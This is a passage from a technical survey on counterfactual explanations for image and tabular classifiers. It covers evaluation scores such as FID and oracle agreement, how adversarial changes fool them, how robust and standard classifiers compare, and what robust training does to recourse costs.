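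Pixel distance is the L1 or L2 norm of the change, or the sum of both. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. Papers usually treat lower values of both as better, so an invisible change scores almost perfectly. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on explaining deepfake detectors, argues that the best LPIPS is an intermediate value, since zero means that nothing in the image changed.

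The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism. Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features in two sets of images:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID is better. When FID compares the originals with their own counterfactuals, it favours methods that barely alter the pixels, as *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out. Split FID (sFID) corrects this by comparing the counterfactuals of one half of the data with the originals of the other half. But an imperceptibly altered photograph of a cat still looks realistic, so sFID should penalise it little. *CounterFlow* (2026) computes FID separately for the chosen class and the original class. If the chosen class is dog, this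 should at least place the altered cat photographs nearer to the cats than to the dogs.

IM1 and IM2, introduced by Van Looveren and Klaise, use autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it. Let A_t be an autoencoder trained on the chosen class, A_o one trained on the original class, and A one trained on all classes. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the scores for a changed input x′ are

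IM1 = ‖x′ − A_t(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − A_o(x′)‖²

IM2 = ‖A_t(x′) − A(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁

Lower scores are better on both metrics. In principle, IM1 should detect adversarial examples. If a handwritten 7 still looks like a 7 after the change, the autoencoder for 7s should reconstruct it better than the one for 9s, and IM1 should exceed 1.

Other scores use a second classifier, the oracle. The oracle score is the share of changed inputs on which the target classifier and the oracle agree. According to *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024), frequent disagreement suggests that the changes are specific to the target classifier's weights. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) object that the score ignores which class the two agree on, so a failed search counts as agreement if both classifiers still give the original class.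 Väth and colleagues prefer oracle target accuracy, the share of changed inputs that the oracle puts in the chosen class, although this also counts images that the target classifier still puts in the original class. The two scores are identical for valid counterfactuals.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces the non-adversarial rate, which is the share of flips that also occur in a copy of the target classifier. The copy is a separately initialised network trained to imitate the classifier's outputs. A method can score well with very few flips, so a companion score, the non-adversarial flip rate, counts the same shared flips as a fraction of all inputs. On a synthetic data set called Square, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports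 a non-adversarial rate of 58% for ACE, a diffusion-based method, but a non-adversarial flip rate of only 1.2%.

### Tiny changes with good scores

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, set out the problem by applying the existing scores to three very different explanation methods:

- The search of Wachter and colleagues, run on pixels with L1 distance, makes tiny changes that resemble attacks. These changes were the test case.
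- The prototype search of Van Looveren and Klaise also follows gradients, but pulls the image towards a typical member of the chosen class. Its images looked about as unrealistic as those of the Wachter search.
- An invertible network, from earlier work by Hvilshøj and colleagues, classifies images and also runs backwards to generate them. It makes larger and more realistic changes.

The experiments used three data sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CelebA-HQ contains faces, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and classified by whether the person wears makeup. FakeMNIST contains digits with random new labels, and ten pixels in the top-left corner encode each label. The digit is irrelevant to the label, so a good counterfactual changes only the corner.

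The table gives the average scores for MNIST and CelebA-HQ. Pixel distance is the sum of the L1 and L2 norms. The images were too small for Inception, so FID uses features from a network identical to the convolutional network that the two gradient searches explained.

| Data set and method | Pixel distance | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wachter search | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73.4% |
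| MNIST, prototype search | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 37.7% |
| MNIST, invertible network | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93.1% |
| CelebA-HQ, Wachter search | 147.0 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| CelebA-HQ, prototype search | 344.0 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| CelebA-HQ, invertible network | 684.3 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

Pixel distance ranked the tiny changes first on both data sets. In one example, two counterfactuals were supposed to turn a 7 into a 9. The distance for the one that still looked like a 7 was one tenth of the distance for the one that looked like a 9.

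FID also gave the tiny changes better scores than the realistic ones on MNIST, although people find it hard to tell which digit the tiny changes are meant to show. On the faces, it ranked the methods correctly. IM1 and IM2 gave the realistic digits better scores on average, though IM2 scored one almost black image better than a recognisable 8. On the faces, their scores for the methods were nearly equal, but slightly better for the tiny changes. One plausible reason is that faces with and without makeup are so similar that either autoencoder can rebuild both.

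Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two replacements, the oracle score and the Label Variation Score. The Label Variation Score needs data with several labels per image. It uses a classifier trained for each label and measures how much each classifier's output probabilities differ between the original and the counterfactual, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Adding makeup should strongly affect the "makeup" classifier, may affect "lipstick", and should not affect "smiling". On FakeMNIST, the score showed that the invertible network changed the label without altering the digit, while both gradient searches also altered the digit. The score cannot detect changes to anything the data set does not label.

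Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the invertible network explains its own decisions while the other two methods explain a different classifier, so the scores partly reflect the classifiers. This weakens the comparison of methods more than it weakens the main finding, that images with no convincing visible change can get good scores.

The oracle score ranked the methods in the expected order on both data sets, but its values are less reassuring. The Wachter search changed the colour values of the faces by about 1% of their range on average, and the oracle still agreed with 83% of the flips. An oracle unaffected by such small changes would have agreed only where it already disagreed with the target classifier about the original photograph. The realistic method scored only seven points higher. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the MNIST pixel values and trained new evaluation networks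 to match, the oracle score of the Wachter search fell from 73% to 48% for the same counterfactuals, so the result depends heavily on which oracle is used.

Newer papers still use most of these scores. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) and Oueslati and colleagues report flip rates and sFID, and *Counter-DECEIVR* reports flip rate, FID and LPIPS. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses IM1 and IM2. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses IM1 with autoencoders for handwritten digits, a setting in which Hvilshøj and colleagues found that IM1 works on average. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues use an oracle score for tabular data that multiplies the probabilities the target classifier and a second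 model give to the chosen class. But Bender and colleagues dropped FID, LPIPS and pixel distance in 2026. They argue that FID is computed over a set of images and so reveals little about any single explanation, and that distances favor many small changes spread over the image.

### Attacks on FID

Inception has no adversarial training, so an attacker can manipulate its features. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. Starting from random noise, they took 100 gradient steps to bring each image's Inception features close to those of a real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID to the ImageNet photographs was 1.05, which is nearly perfect. The researchers also changed real photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel value, pushing the features as far as possible from their original values. The changed photographs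 looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was about 7,900.

Their robust version, R-FID, uses the same formula but takes its features from an adversarially trained Inception network. The same attack on the more robust of their two networks raised R-FID only to 4.5. This value is not directly comparable with FID, which uses different features, but visible random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave an R-FID of about 17. R-FID was therefore lower for the imperceptible attack than for the visible noise, as it should be. Larger attacks still worked, and changes of up to 0.03 raised R-FID to 265.

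A search for counterfactuals is not normally designed to change Inception's output, but it may produce patterns that affect Inception as well as the target classifier. Such patterns are less likely to make an image score as realistic with R-FID. Zaher and colleagues report both FID and R-FID and found larger differences between methods with R-FID. But if the reference set contains every class, R-FID cannot detect that a counterfactual still looks like its original class, because an altered cat that still looks like a cat is realistic.

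The 2022 paper *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* reports a related failure of ordinary FID. Two standard classifiers produced no meaningful counterfactuals, yet their FID scores were low when the search started from images like their training data. The scores were high only when the search started from unrelated images, which would have needed visible changes to look realistic.

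### Changes that transfer

Hvilshøj and colleagues assume in both of their replacement scores that adversarial changes are specific to one model, but they concede that an attack on the target classifier may also work on the oracle. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed such transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial changes alter patterns that really predict the class. If so, we should expect transfer, because two classifiers trained on the same data can learn the same patterns.

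In the earlier example with one strong and 400 weak features, lowering every feature by 0.1 flips the target classifier's answer. Suppose an oracle trained on the same data gives the strong feature a weight of 1.5 instead of 2, and each weak feature the same weight of 0.1. The same change lowers the oracle's score from 3.5 to −0.65, so its answer flips too and it fails to detect the adversarial change, although the strong feature has fallen only from 1 to 0.9. An oracle that used only the strong feature would keep its answer.

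In 2026 Bender and colleagues noted that the usual scores, including their own, can miss adversarial changes. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data gets a perfect non-adversarial rate, whether or not it changes anything meaningful. It can also score well on diversity and sparsity if it affects the oracle network used to measure them. They therefore give most weight to Gain, which measures whether retraining on the counterfactuals makes a classifier more accurate on real images.

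Their example is SCE, the method they introduced in 2025. On blond-hair recognition, the copy confirmed 96.5% of SCE's flips. They then displayed unfiltered counterfactuals for sixteen randomly drawn faces and found that SCE often changed the classifier's prediction by painting masks and textures that do not belong on a face. They judged this by eye from one training run, in a paper that promotes a newer method, but they were criticising their own earlier work.

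The design of SCE probably explains the high rate. According to Bender and colleagues (2025), SCE searches with the gradients of a smoothed copy of the target classifier, to avoid small irregularities in the classifier's response. The non-adversarial rate is then measured by testing the result on another copy of the same classifier. A change found with one copy has a good chance of working on the other, even if it means nothing to a person.

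### What an independent oracle would need

Adding more oracles of the same kind does not stop adversarial changes from transferring to them. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* averages the oracle score over ten runs with different oracles, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but not of any weakness that all ten share. Väth and colleagues use a committee of networks with different architectures, all trained on the same data set. Training an oracle on other data should help, but Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes can transfer in that case too.

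A robust oracle is better at detecting faint patterns, but only for changes of roughly the kind and size used in its training. The oracle should also not be used in the search. Zaher and colleagues guide their search with one robust network and measure distances with another of a different architecture. This prevents direct overfitting to the score, though two robust image networks may still respond to the same patterns.

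The cleanest oracle is the one for the Square data set, which involves no learning. The class depends on the brightness of a small square whose position is known, so Bender and colleagues can read the brightness directly from the image. Hair colour in photographs can't be measured this way, so they used a version of CLIP, a large pretrained image network, which they trained further on the same annotations that their own method uses. They acknowledge that this favours their method and say they found no independent network reliable enough to replace it.

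One can estimate how independent an oracle is by running an ordinary adversarial attack on the target classifier and counting how often the oracle's prediction also changes. An explanation method's oracle score means little unless it is well above that rate. In the study by Hvilshøj and colleagues, the Wachter search serves roughly as this baseline. It scored 83% on the face images, so other methods had little room to score higher.

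Even a fully independent oracle would not measure faithfulness. If a tumour classifier relies on the hospital's name, as in the earlier example, a counterfactual that erases the name explains its decision very well. But the prediction of an oracle that recognises tumours would not change, so the score would count this flip as a failure. Väth and colleagues accept this, and say that a low oracle target accuracy should not count against the explanation method, because it may show that the classifier relies on the wrong features. A copy trained to imitate the classifier would probably also use the name, so its prediction would flip too, but it might also flip for a meaningless pattern that transfers. Since the independent oracle's prediction flips for neither change and the copy's may flip for both, telling the two changes apart requires either looking at the images or knowing in advance which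 features the classifier uses.

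## Comparing robust and standard image classifiers

Scores computed by neural networks often miss adversarial changes. Researchers can instead run the same simple search on a robust classifier and a standard one, without a generative model to make the results realistic, and compare the images by eye. Any difference between the images must come from the classifiers.

### Gradient steps that draw objects

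Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that an attack on a robust classifier tends to add visible characteristics of the wrong class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this side effect into a way of making pictures. They gave adversarial training to a ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To draw an image of class y, they start from a random pattern x₀ with roughly the colours and layout of that class, and take gradient steps to

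minimise loss(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

This is an ordinary targeted attack with a large budget. On the robust classifier, it produces recognisable images of animals and objects, and the published samples come from randomly chosen classes. The same steps also turned photographs of horses into zebras and apples into oranges, using a robust classifier for each pair of classes.

The robust classifier's images scored higher than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards images that the Inception network classifies confidently. They did much worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which transfer to Inception and make it confident. The images therefore probably contain both objects that people can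 see and patterns that affect networks. The classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a classifier can produce good images without being accurate.

When the robust training used the L∞ norm, the counterfactual search for the horse and zebra classifier changed the background instead of the animal. Although the result is a poor picture of a zebra, it is still a good explanation because it suggests that the classifier had learned to tell the two animals apart by their surroundings.

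### A fixed budget

Wachter and colleagues search for the smallest change that reaches a target score. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, fix the size of the change instead and ask how confident the classifier can become. Their visual counterfactual for an image x and a class t is the image z that

maximises p_t(z), subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε and pixel values between 0 and 1

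where p_t is the probability the classifier gives to class t. The result usually lies well beyond the decision boundary, so it shows a clear case of the class instead of a borderline one. The price is that some of the visible change may have been unnecessary for the flip, and Freiesleben's warning about changes that are larger than they need to be applies here. The class t can also be the one the classifier already chose, in which case the new image shows what would make it more certain.

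This search fails completely for a standard classifier. The classifier's confidence in the target class jumps almost immediately, whichever class is chosen, and the only visible change to the image is fine-grained noise.

Adversarial training fixes this but leaves another fault, which is that the classifier can be very confident about images unlike anything in its training data. Augustin and colleagues designed a training method called RATIO to correct it. RATIO minimises the sum of two averages:

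average over training images of [ max of loss(z, y) over ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε₁ ] + λ · average over unrelated images of [ max of loss(z, uniform) over ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε₂ ]

The first average is the one used in ordinary adversarial training. In the second, the target for an unrelated image is equal probability for every class, and the attacker tries to make the classifier confident in some class. The aim is a classifier whose confidence rises only when features of a class appear.

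The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack in the third column may change each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. The last column gives the average confidence on images from other data sets (lower is better).

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
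| Adversarial training, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| ACET (second average attacked, first one ordinary) | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% |
| JEM-0 (also trained as a generative model) | 92.8% | 40.5% | 69.7% |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

Counterfactuals from RATIO and from adversarial training at radius 0.5 looked very similar. Both added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. ACET and JEM-0 gave worse images, and JEM-0's had many artefacts. On photographs of house numbers, RATIO's counterfactuals had fewer artefacts than those from adversarial training. On larger photographs, RATIO added features of the right class, but often in the wrong place, so the images looked synthetic.

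For ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the second average made little visible difference. It helped more when the search started from an unrelated image. Both kinds of classifier produced class features from these starting images, but the adversarially trained one became confident before any strong features were visible. Augustin and colleagues judged all of this by eye from example images and did not count how often each method succeeded.

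### Why an L1.5 budget

On ImageNet, a search with an L2 budget alters the background as well as the object, even with a robust classifier. An L1 budget concentrates the changes in a few isolated pixels, which take on unnaturally extreme colours. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* proposes the L1.5 norm as a compromise. To compute it, each absolute change is raised to the power 1.5, and the sum of the results is raised to the power 2/3.

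A linear score with weights w shows why this works. Among changes with a given Lp norm, the one that raises the score most alters each pixel in proportion to |w|^(1/(p−1)). For L2 the power is 1, so a pixel with ten times the weight changes ten times as much. For L1.5 the power is 2, so the same pixel changes a hundred times as much. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit, and in the limit only the pixel with the largest |w| changes.

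In the earlier example with one strong feature and 400 weak ones, the smallest L1.5 change that flips the answer lowers the strong feature by about 1.9 and each weak feature by about 0.005. Together, the weak features account for 5% of the flip, compared with 50% under L2.

On 2,048 photographs with outlined objects, the researchers scored how well the changed area matched the object, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05 for L1, 0.38 for L1.5 and 0.35 for L2. L1.5's gain over L2 is small on this measure, but it can be large for a single image. When the search turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the changes lay on average 78 pixels outside the dog with the L2 budget and 3 pixels outside it with L1.5.

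### The Frank–Wolfe search

No efficient way exists to move an image back inside an L1.5 budget after each gradient step, as the usual attack would require, so the paper uses a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the permitted set:

1. Compute the gradient w of the log-probability of the chosen class at the current image.
2. Treat w as the weights of a linear score, and find the permitted image s with the highest linear score. An image is permitted if it lies within the L1.5 budget of the original and all its pixel values are between 0 and 1.
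3. Replace the current image x by (1 − γ)x + γs, which lies on the straight line between x and s. Every point on that line is also permitted.
4. Repeat for 75 steps. The fraction γ shrinks as the search goes on, and shrinks faster if progress stalls.

The second step has an exact solution. Relative to the original image, pixel i moves in the direction of the sign of wᵢ by the smaller of (|wᵢ| / 1.5μ)² and the room it has left before it becomes fully dark or fully bright. The algorithm chooses a single μ for all pixels so that the whole change uses up the budget. Earlier Frank–Wolfe attacks ignored the limits on pixel values at this stage and cut off the excess afterwards, which wastes part of the budget. The search runs from five random starting points and keeps the image with the highest probability.

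The researchers ran the search with the sparser L1.5 norm on a standard ResNet-50 and on robust ones. Even with this norm, the standard network reached high confidence without any visible feature of the chosen class. In the linear example, L1.5 was enough to make the strong feature dominate because that feature had twenty times the weight of any other. Standard networks trained on real photographs evidently have no such dominant, readable direction.

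Robustness does not guarantee good counterfactuals. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with random noise instead of adversarial attacks kept 71% accuracy under an L2 attack, but its counterfactuals barely changed the image and showed few features of the new class. Another classifier, trained adversarially with a perceptual distance instead of a norm, produced counterfactuals with strong artefacts.

### Spurious features in ImageNet

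The L1.5 counterfactuals exposed several faults in the robust ImageNet classifier. When the chosen class was "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, the search kept adding text-like marks. The researchers inspected the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs and found watermarks on 90 of them, 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. Almost none contained any other text.

The contrast was clearer for the shark classes. Starting from a photograph of a coral reef, the search for "tiger shark" produced a shark coming in from the left, but the search for "white shark" produced only a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks show the bars of the cage that protects the photographer. Similarly, counterfactuals for "tench", a fish, contained parts of people.

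All of these are spurious features. A method that forced every counterfactual to show a convincing shark would have hidden the problem. The search found it without a photograph of a white shark, which a method that highlights the important parts of an existing image would have needed.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes in every direction, so it is not obvious why the remaining sensitivity corresponds to features such as ears and antlers. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this using the data manifold. A small change to any image on the manifold splits into a part along the manifold, which leads to other realistic images, and a part at right angles to it, which leads away from them. They call a model off-manifold robust if the second part affects its output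 much less than the whole change does.

Their first theorem connects this property to the gradient. For a very small random change u, the output moves by about ∇f · u. If every entry of u has variance σ², the average squared movement is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the off-manifold part of u acts, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The ratio of the two is

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

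which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A model is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies almost along the manifold, and a step along such a gradient leads towards other realistic images.

The theorem is close to a restatement, so the explanation depends on why robust training should produce off-manifold robustness. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this happens with a related method, which adds the penalty λ‖∇f‖² to the training loss. The penalty is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. To classify its training images, a model must respond to some differences between them, and those differences lie along the manifold. Reducing the on-manifold part therefore lowers accuracy, while reducing the off-manifold part does not, so training should remove the off-manifold part first. They leave a rigorous proof to future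 work.

A second theorem describes the best possible classifier, which is based on the true distribution of every class. If each image divides into a signal, such as a bird, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the label, the gradient of this classifier lies entirely in the signal. The division does not always exist. In a data set as varied as ImageNet, the background often carries information about the class.

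For the measurements, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions along the manifold, perturbed images along those directions and at right angles to them, and recorded how much the output changed. To judge the gradients, they used LPIPS to compare each one with the direction in which a diffusion model considers the image more probable. They found three regimes:

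- Weak robustness: the model is accurate but more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it, and its gradients look like noise.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it, which has hardly changed. The model is still accurate, and its gradients most resemble those of the diffusion model.
- Excessive robustness: the model has also become insensitive to changes along the manifold. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less like those of the diffusion model.

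*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* compares counterfactuals from CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with five L2 radii. A radius of 0.1 was too small to produce good images, radii from 0.25 to 0.75 produced similar images, and a radius of 1.0 produced more artefacts. Accuracy fell from 91.6% at the smallest radius to 80.6% at the largest.

The account is hard to reconcile with that of Ilyas and colleagues. If real images never vary in the off-manifold directions, patterns in those directions cannot help a classifier on ordinary data, and losing them should not reduce its accuracy there. Their non-robust features do help on ordinary data, so they would have to lie along the manifold. But the experiments used the manifold of an autoencoder, which discards faint detail when it compresses an image, so a faint pattern that predicts the class could count as off-manifold. The measurements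 therefore do not show whether moderate robust training removes useless sensitivity or useful patterns that people cannot see.

### Real changes that robust classifiers ignore

The third regime suggests that robust classifiers lose some meaningful features too. Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, using counterfactuals made without a classifier. They generated images of a chosen class with a diffusion model, pulling each image towards an existing photograph at every denoising step so that the result belonged to the new class but stayed close to the original. They made two counterfactuals per class for each of 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, and did the same for the house numbers, giving 200,000 for each dataset. They then trained classifiers with increasing L2 radii.

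| Training radius, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 84.9% |
| 1.0 | 76.2% |
| 1.5 | 66.2% |
| 2.0 | 58.4% |

Robust classifiers lost accuracy even on their training images, and were more likely to misclassify an unaltered one if its counterfactuals were close to it. Distance to the counterfactuals accounted for 39% of the variance in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on the house-number dataset. When given the counterfactuals as inputs, robust classifiers often predicted the original image's label, while standard classifiers mostly predicted the new class.

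Geometry explains part of this. If two images of different classes are a distance of 1 apart, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can move both to their midpoint, and no classifier can give that point both labels. Many of the house-number counterfactuals were at about this distance, and training on that data set failed at radii of 0.5 and above. Yeats and colleagues suggest that the two are connected.

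Yeats and colleagues conclude that non-robust features overlap considerably with meaningful ones, contrary to the common assumption that people cannot interpret non-robust features. For large radii, this follows almost directly from the definition of a non-robust feature, because a radius large enough to turn one digit into another permits visible, meaningful changes. The claim that the overlap exists at small radii is more interesting, but the evidence for it is weaker. Yeats and colleagues checked the class of their counterfactuals mainly with standard classifiers, which may classify images by faint patterns that the diffusion model has learned from the same photographs. They also saw the diffusion method sometimes fail on the house numbers.

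The loss of small meaningful features matters more to a doctor than the loss of faint noise. An early tumour may change only a few pixels. If a robust classifier ignores such a change, its counterfactuals will show large, obvious tumours. These counterfactuals describe the classifier correctly but could suggest that small tumours are harmless.

Robust classifiers can also separate classes differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used BigGAN to make 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched people's choices on 49% to 51% of the images made to have it disagree with another classifier, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of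 the time.

The average of 50% follows from the design, because people can side with only one of two classifiers that disagree. None of the four stood out, which is informative, but a further test provides stronger evidence. Reznik and colleagues ran the same images through 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with participants more often. Adversarial training constrains a classifier only near its training images, and a search with a large budget can go far beyond them.

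The study included no standard classifiers, so it does not show that robust training fails to help. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images in which people mostly sided with the robust classifier when it disagreed with a standard one.

### Explaining a replacement

Suppose a doctor asks why a hospital's standard classifier made a decision, and an engineer trains a robust classifier on the same scans because its counterfactuals are readable. Those counterfactuals describe the robust classifier's decisions, which can differ greatly from the standard one's. In the ImageNet experiments with L1.5 budgets, the standard ResNet-50 was right on 76.0% of test images and the robust one on 57.5%. The standard network was therefore right and the robust one wrong on at least 18.5% of the images, and for those images an explanation of the robust network's answer cannot explain the standard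 network's.

A robust classifier can still suggest hypotheses that the engineer tests on the classifier in use. The paper that introduced the L1.5 method did this with the watermark, adding an imitation of the iStockphoto mark to the test photographs and measuring precision, the share of images the classifier labels "Granny Smith" that actually show one.

| Classifier | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
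|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Standard EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 90.3% | 68.3% |

Both standard networks also began to detect apples that were not there, so they shared the fault found in the robust network. This procedure works for visible patterns that both kinds of classifier use, but it cannot reveal the patterns that adversarial training removed, which distinguish the standard classifier from the robust one used in its place. Some diffusion methods keep the standard classifier but use a robust model's gradients for the search, so they have the same problem to a lesser degree.

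The hospital could instead adopt the robust classifier, so that the explanations describe the model in use, but it would lose accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 robust ImageNet models on the public leaderboard RobustBench with standard ones. The robust models were on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best standard model, which reaches 91.0%, and 8.5 points less accurate than standard models of the same architecture. The most robust model correctly classified 78.8% of unaltered photographs and 62.1% under attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

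The gap has narrowed. Newly published robust models averaged 25 points below the best standard model in accuracy in 2019 and about 14 points below it in 2024. But when Bunzel made the comparison in July 2026, the leaderboard had no robust model newer than 2024. The same-architecture figure may also understate the gap, because several of the standard networks in that comparison use an older training recipe although better ones are available.

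## Robust training and recourse on tabular data

Robust image classifiers give readable counterfactuals but are less accurate. When a classifier makes decisions about people, adversarial training may also make its counterfactual explanations harder to act on. A refused loan applicant can use such an explanation as advice on what to change, which researchers call recourse. They call the effort of following this advice its cost, and usually approximate it by the distance between the original application and the changed one. Adversarial training makes a classifier ignore small changes, so the nearest application it would accept may be further away.

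### How cost and validity change

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, tested this on Adult, German Credit and a version of COMPAS with 18,876 defendants. For each data set they trained logistic regressions and small neural networks, both normally and with adversarial training at seven strengths, from ε = 0.02 to 0.3. They then generated recourse with four methods:

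- the search of Wachter and colleagues
- C-CHVAE, which searches inside a generative model
- Growing Spheres, which samples random points around the applicant and adjusts the radius until it finds a nearby one with the desired answer
- ROAR, which looks for advice that stays valid if the model changes slightly.

Recourse cost, measured as L2 distance, rose with ε on all three data sets and was always higher for the robust models than for the standard ones. Krishna and colleagues plot the increases as curves but give no summary numbers. On Adult, the gaps in cost and validity at ε = 0.3 stayed about the same when they made the networks deeper or wider.

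Validity fell as ε rose, and on average it reached zero for models trained with ε above 0.2. The searches had limited resources, so they may have missed acceptable applications. A strongly robust model might also classify nearly everyone the same way, and then no nearby change would help. The average cost covers every test case, so at the highest values of ε it apparently includes large changes that still failed.

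*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, 2023) questions whether adversarial training must raise the cost of recourse. Ordinary adversarial training uses one radius for all training examples, although nobody knows the right radius for loan applications. Hardy instead used methods that adapt the radius to each example, and found that they made models more robust with little effect on the cost of recourse.

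### What the bounds prove

Krishna and colleagues also derive bounds on the differences in cost and validity. For linear models trained by gradient descent from the same starting weights, they first show that the standard weights w and the robust weights w_R differ by at most

Δ = Nη(‖x‖ + ε√d)

where N is the number of training epochs, η the learning rate and d the number of input variables. For the search of Wachter and colleagues, with the penalty λ now multiplying the distance, they conclude that the two costs differ by at most

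λ(2‖w‖ + Δ) / (‖w‖(‖w‖ − Δ))

This requires a small λ, a missing score of at most 1 and a Δ smaller than ‖w‖. The last condition is hard to meet because Δ grows with every epoch. With 100 epochs, a learning rate of 0.01, 20 variables, ‖x‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, Δ is about 1.45, so the bound applies only if ‖w‖ is larger than that. The leading λ also appears to be a mistake, because minimising the stated objective does not produce it and it is missing from the corresponding formula for neural networks.

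For very wide neural networks, they use an approximation called the neural tangent kernel, which makes the trained network's output computable in closed form. If g and g_R are the gradients of the standard and robust networks' outputs with respect to the input, the costs differ by at most

1/‖g‖ + 1/‖g_R‖

Each term is the largest possible cost for one of the networks, again assuming a missing score of at most 1. Two costs cannot differ by more than the sum of their maximums, so this bound would hold for any two networks, robust or not. The bound for C-CHVAE has the same form as the one Pawelczyk and colleagues derived for that method and is just as loose.

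None of these bounds predicts which model requires larger changes for recourse. In the earlier example with one strong and 400 weak features, dropping the weak features increased the smallest change needed to flip the prediction in L∞ but decreased it in L2. The evidence that robust models require larger changes for recourse therefore comes entirely from the experiments.

Another theorem says that recourse is at least as valid for the standard linear model f as for the robust one if

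|f(x′_R) − f(x′)| ≤ Δ‖x′_R‖

where x′ and x′_R are the counterfactuals for the standard and the robust model, and validity means the probability that each model gives to the desired outcome. The proof does not establish this. If both searches return the same application, the left side is zero and the condition always holds, yet the robust model may still give that application the higher probability.

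### Whether cheap recourse was worth having

The extra effort matters less if the easier advice was bad. Suppose a standard model's score depends partly on hundreds of weak patterns in an applicant's account history. These patterns predict repayment among people who are not trying to influence them. An applicant who follows advice based on the model and changes each one slightly may be accepted without becoming any more able to repay. The applicant could then default, and the bank could retrain the model so that the same advice no longer works for others.

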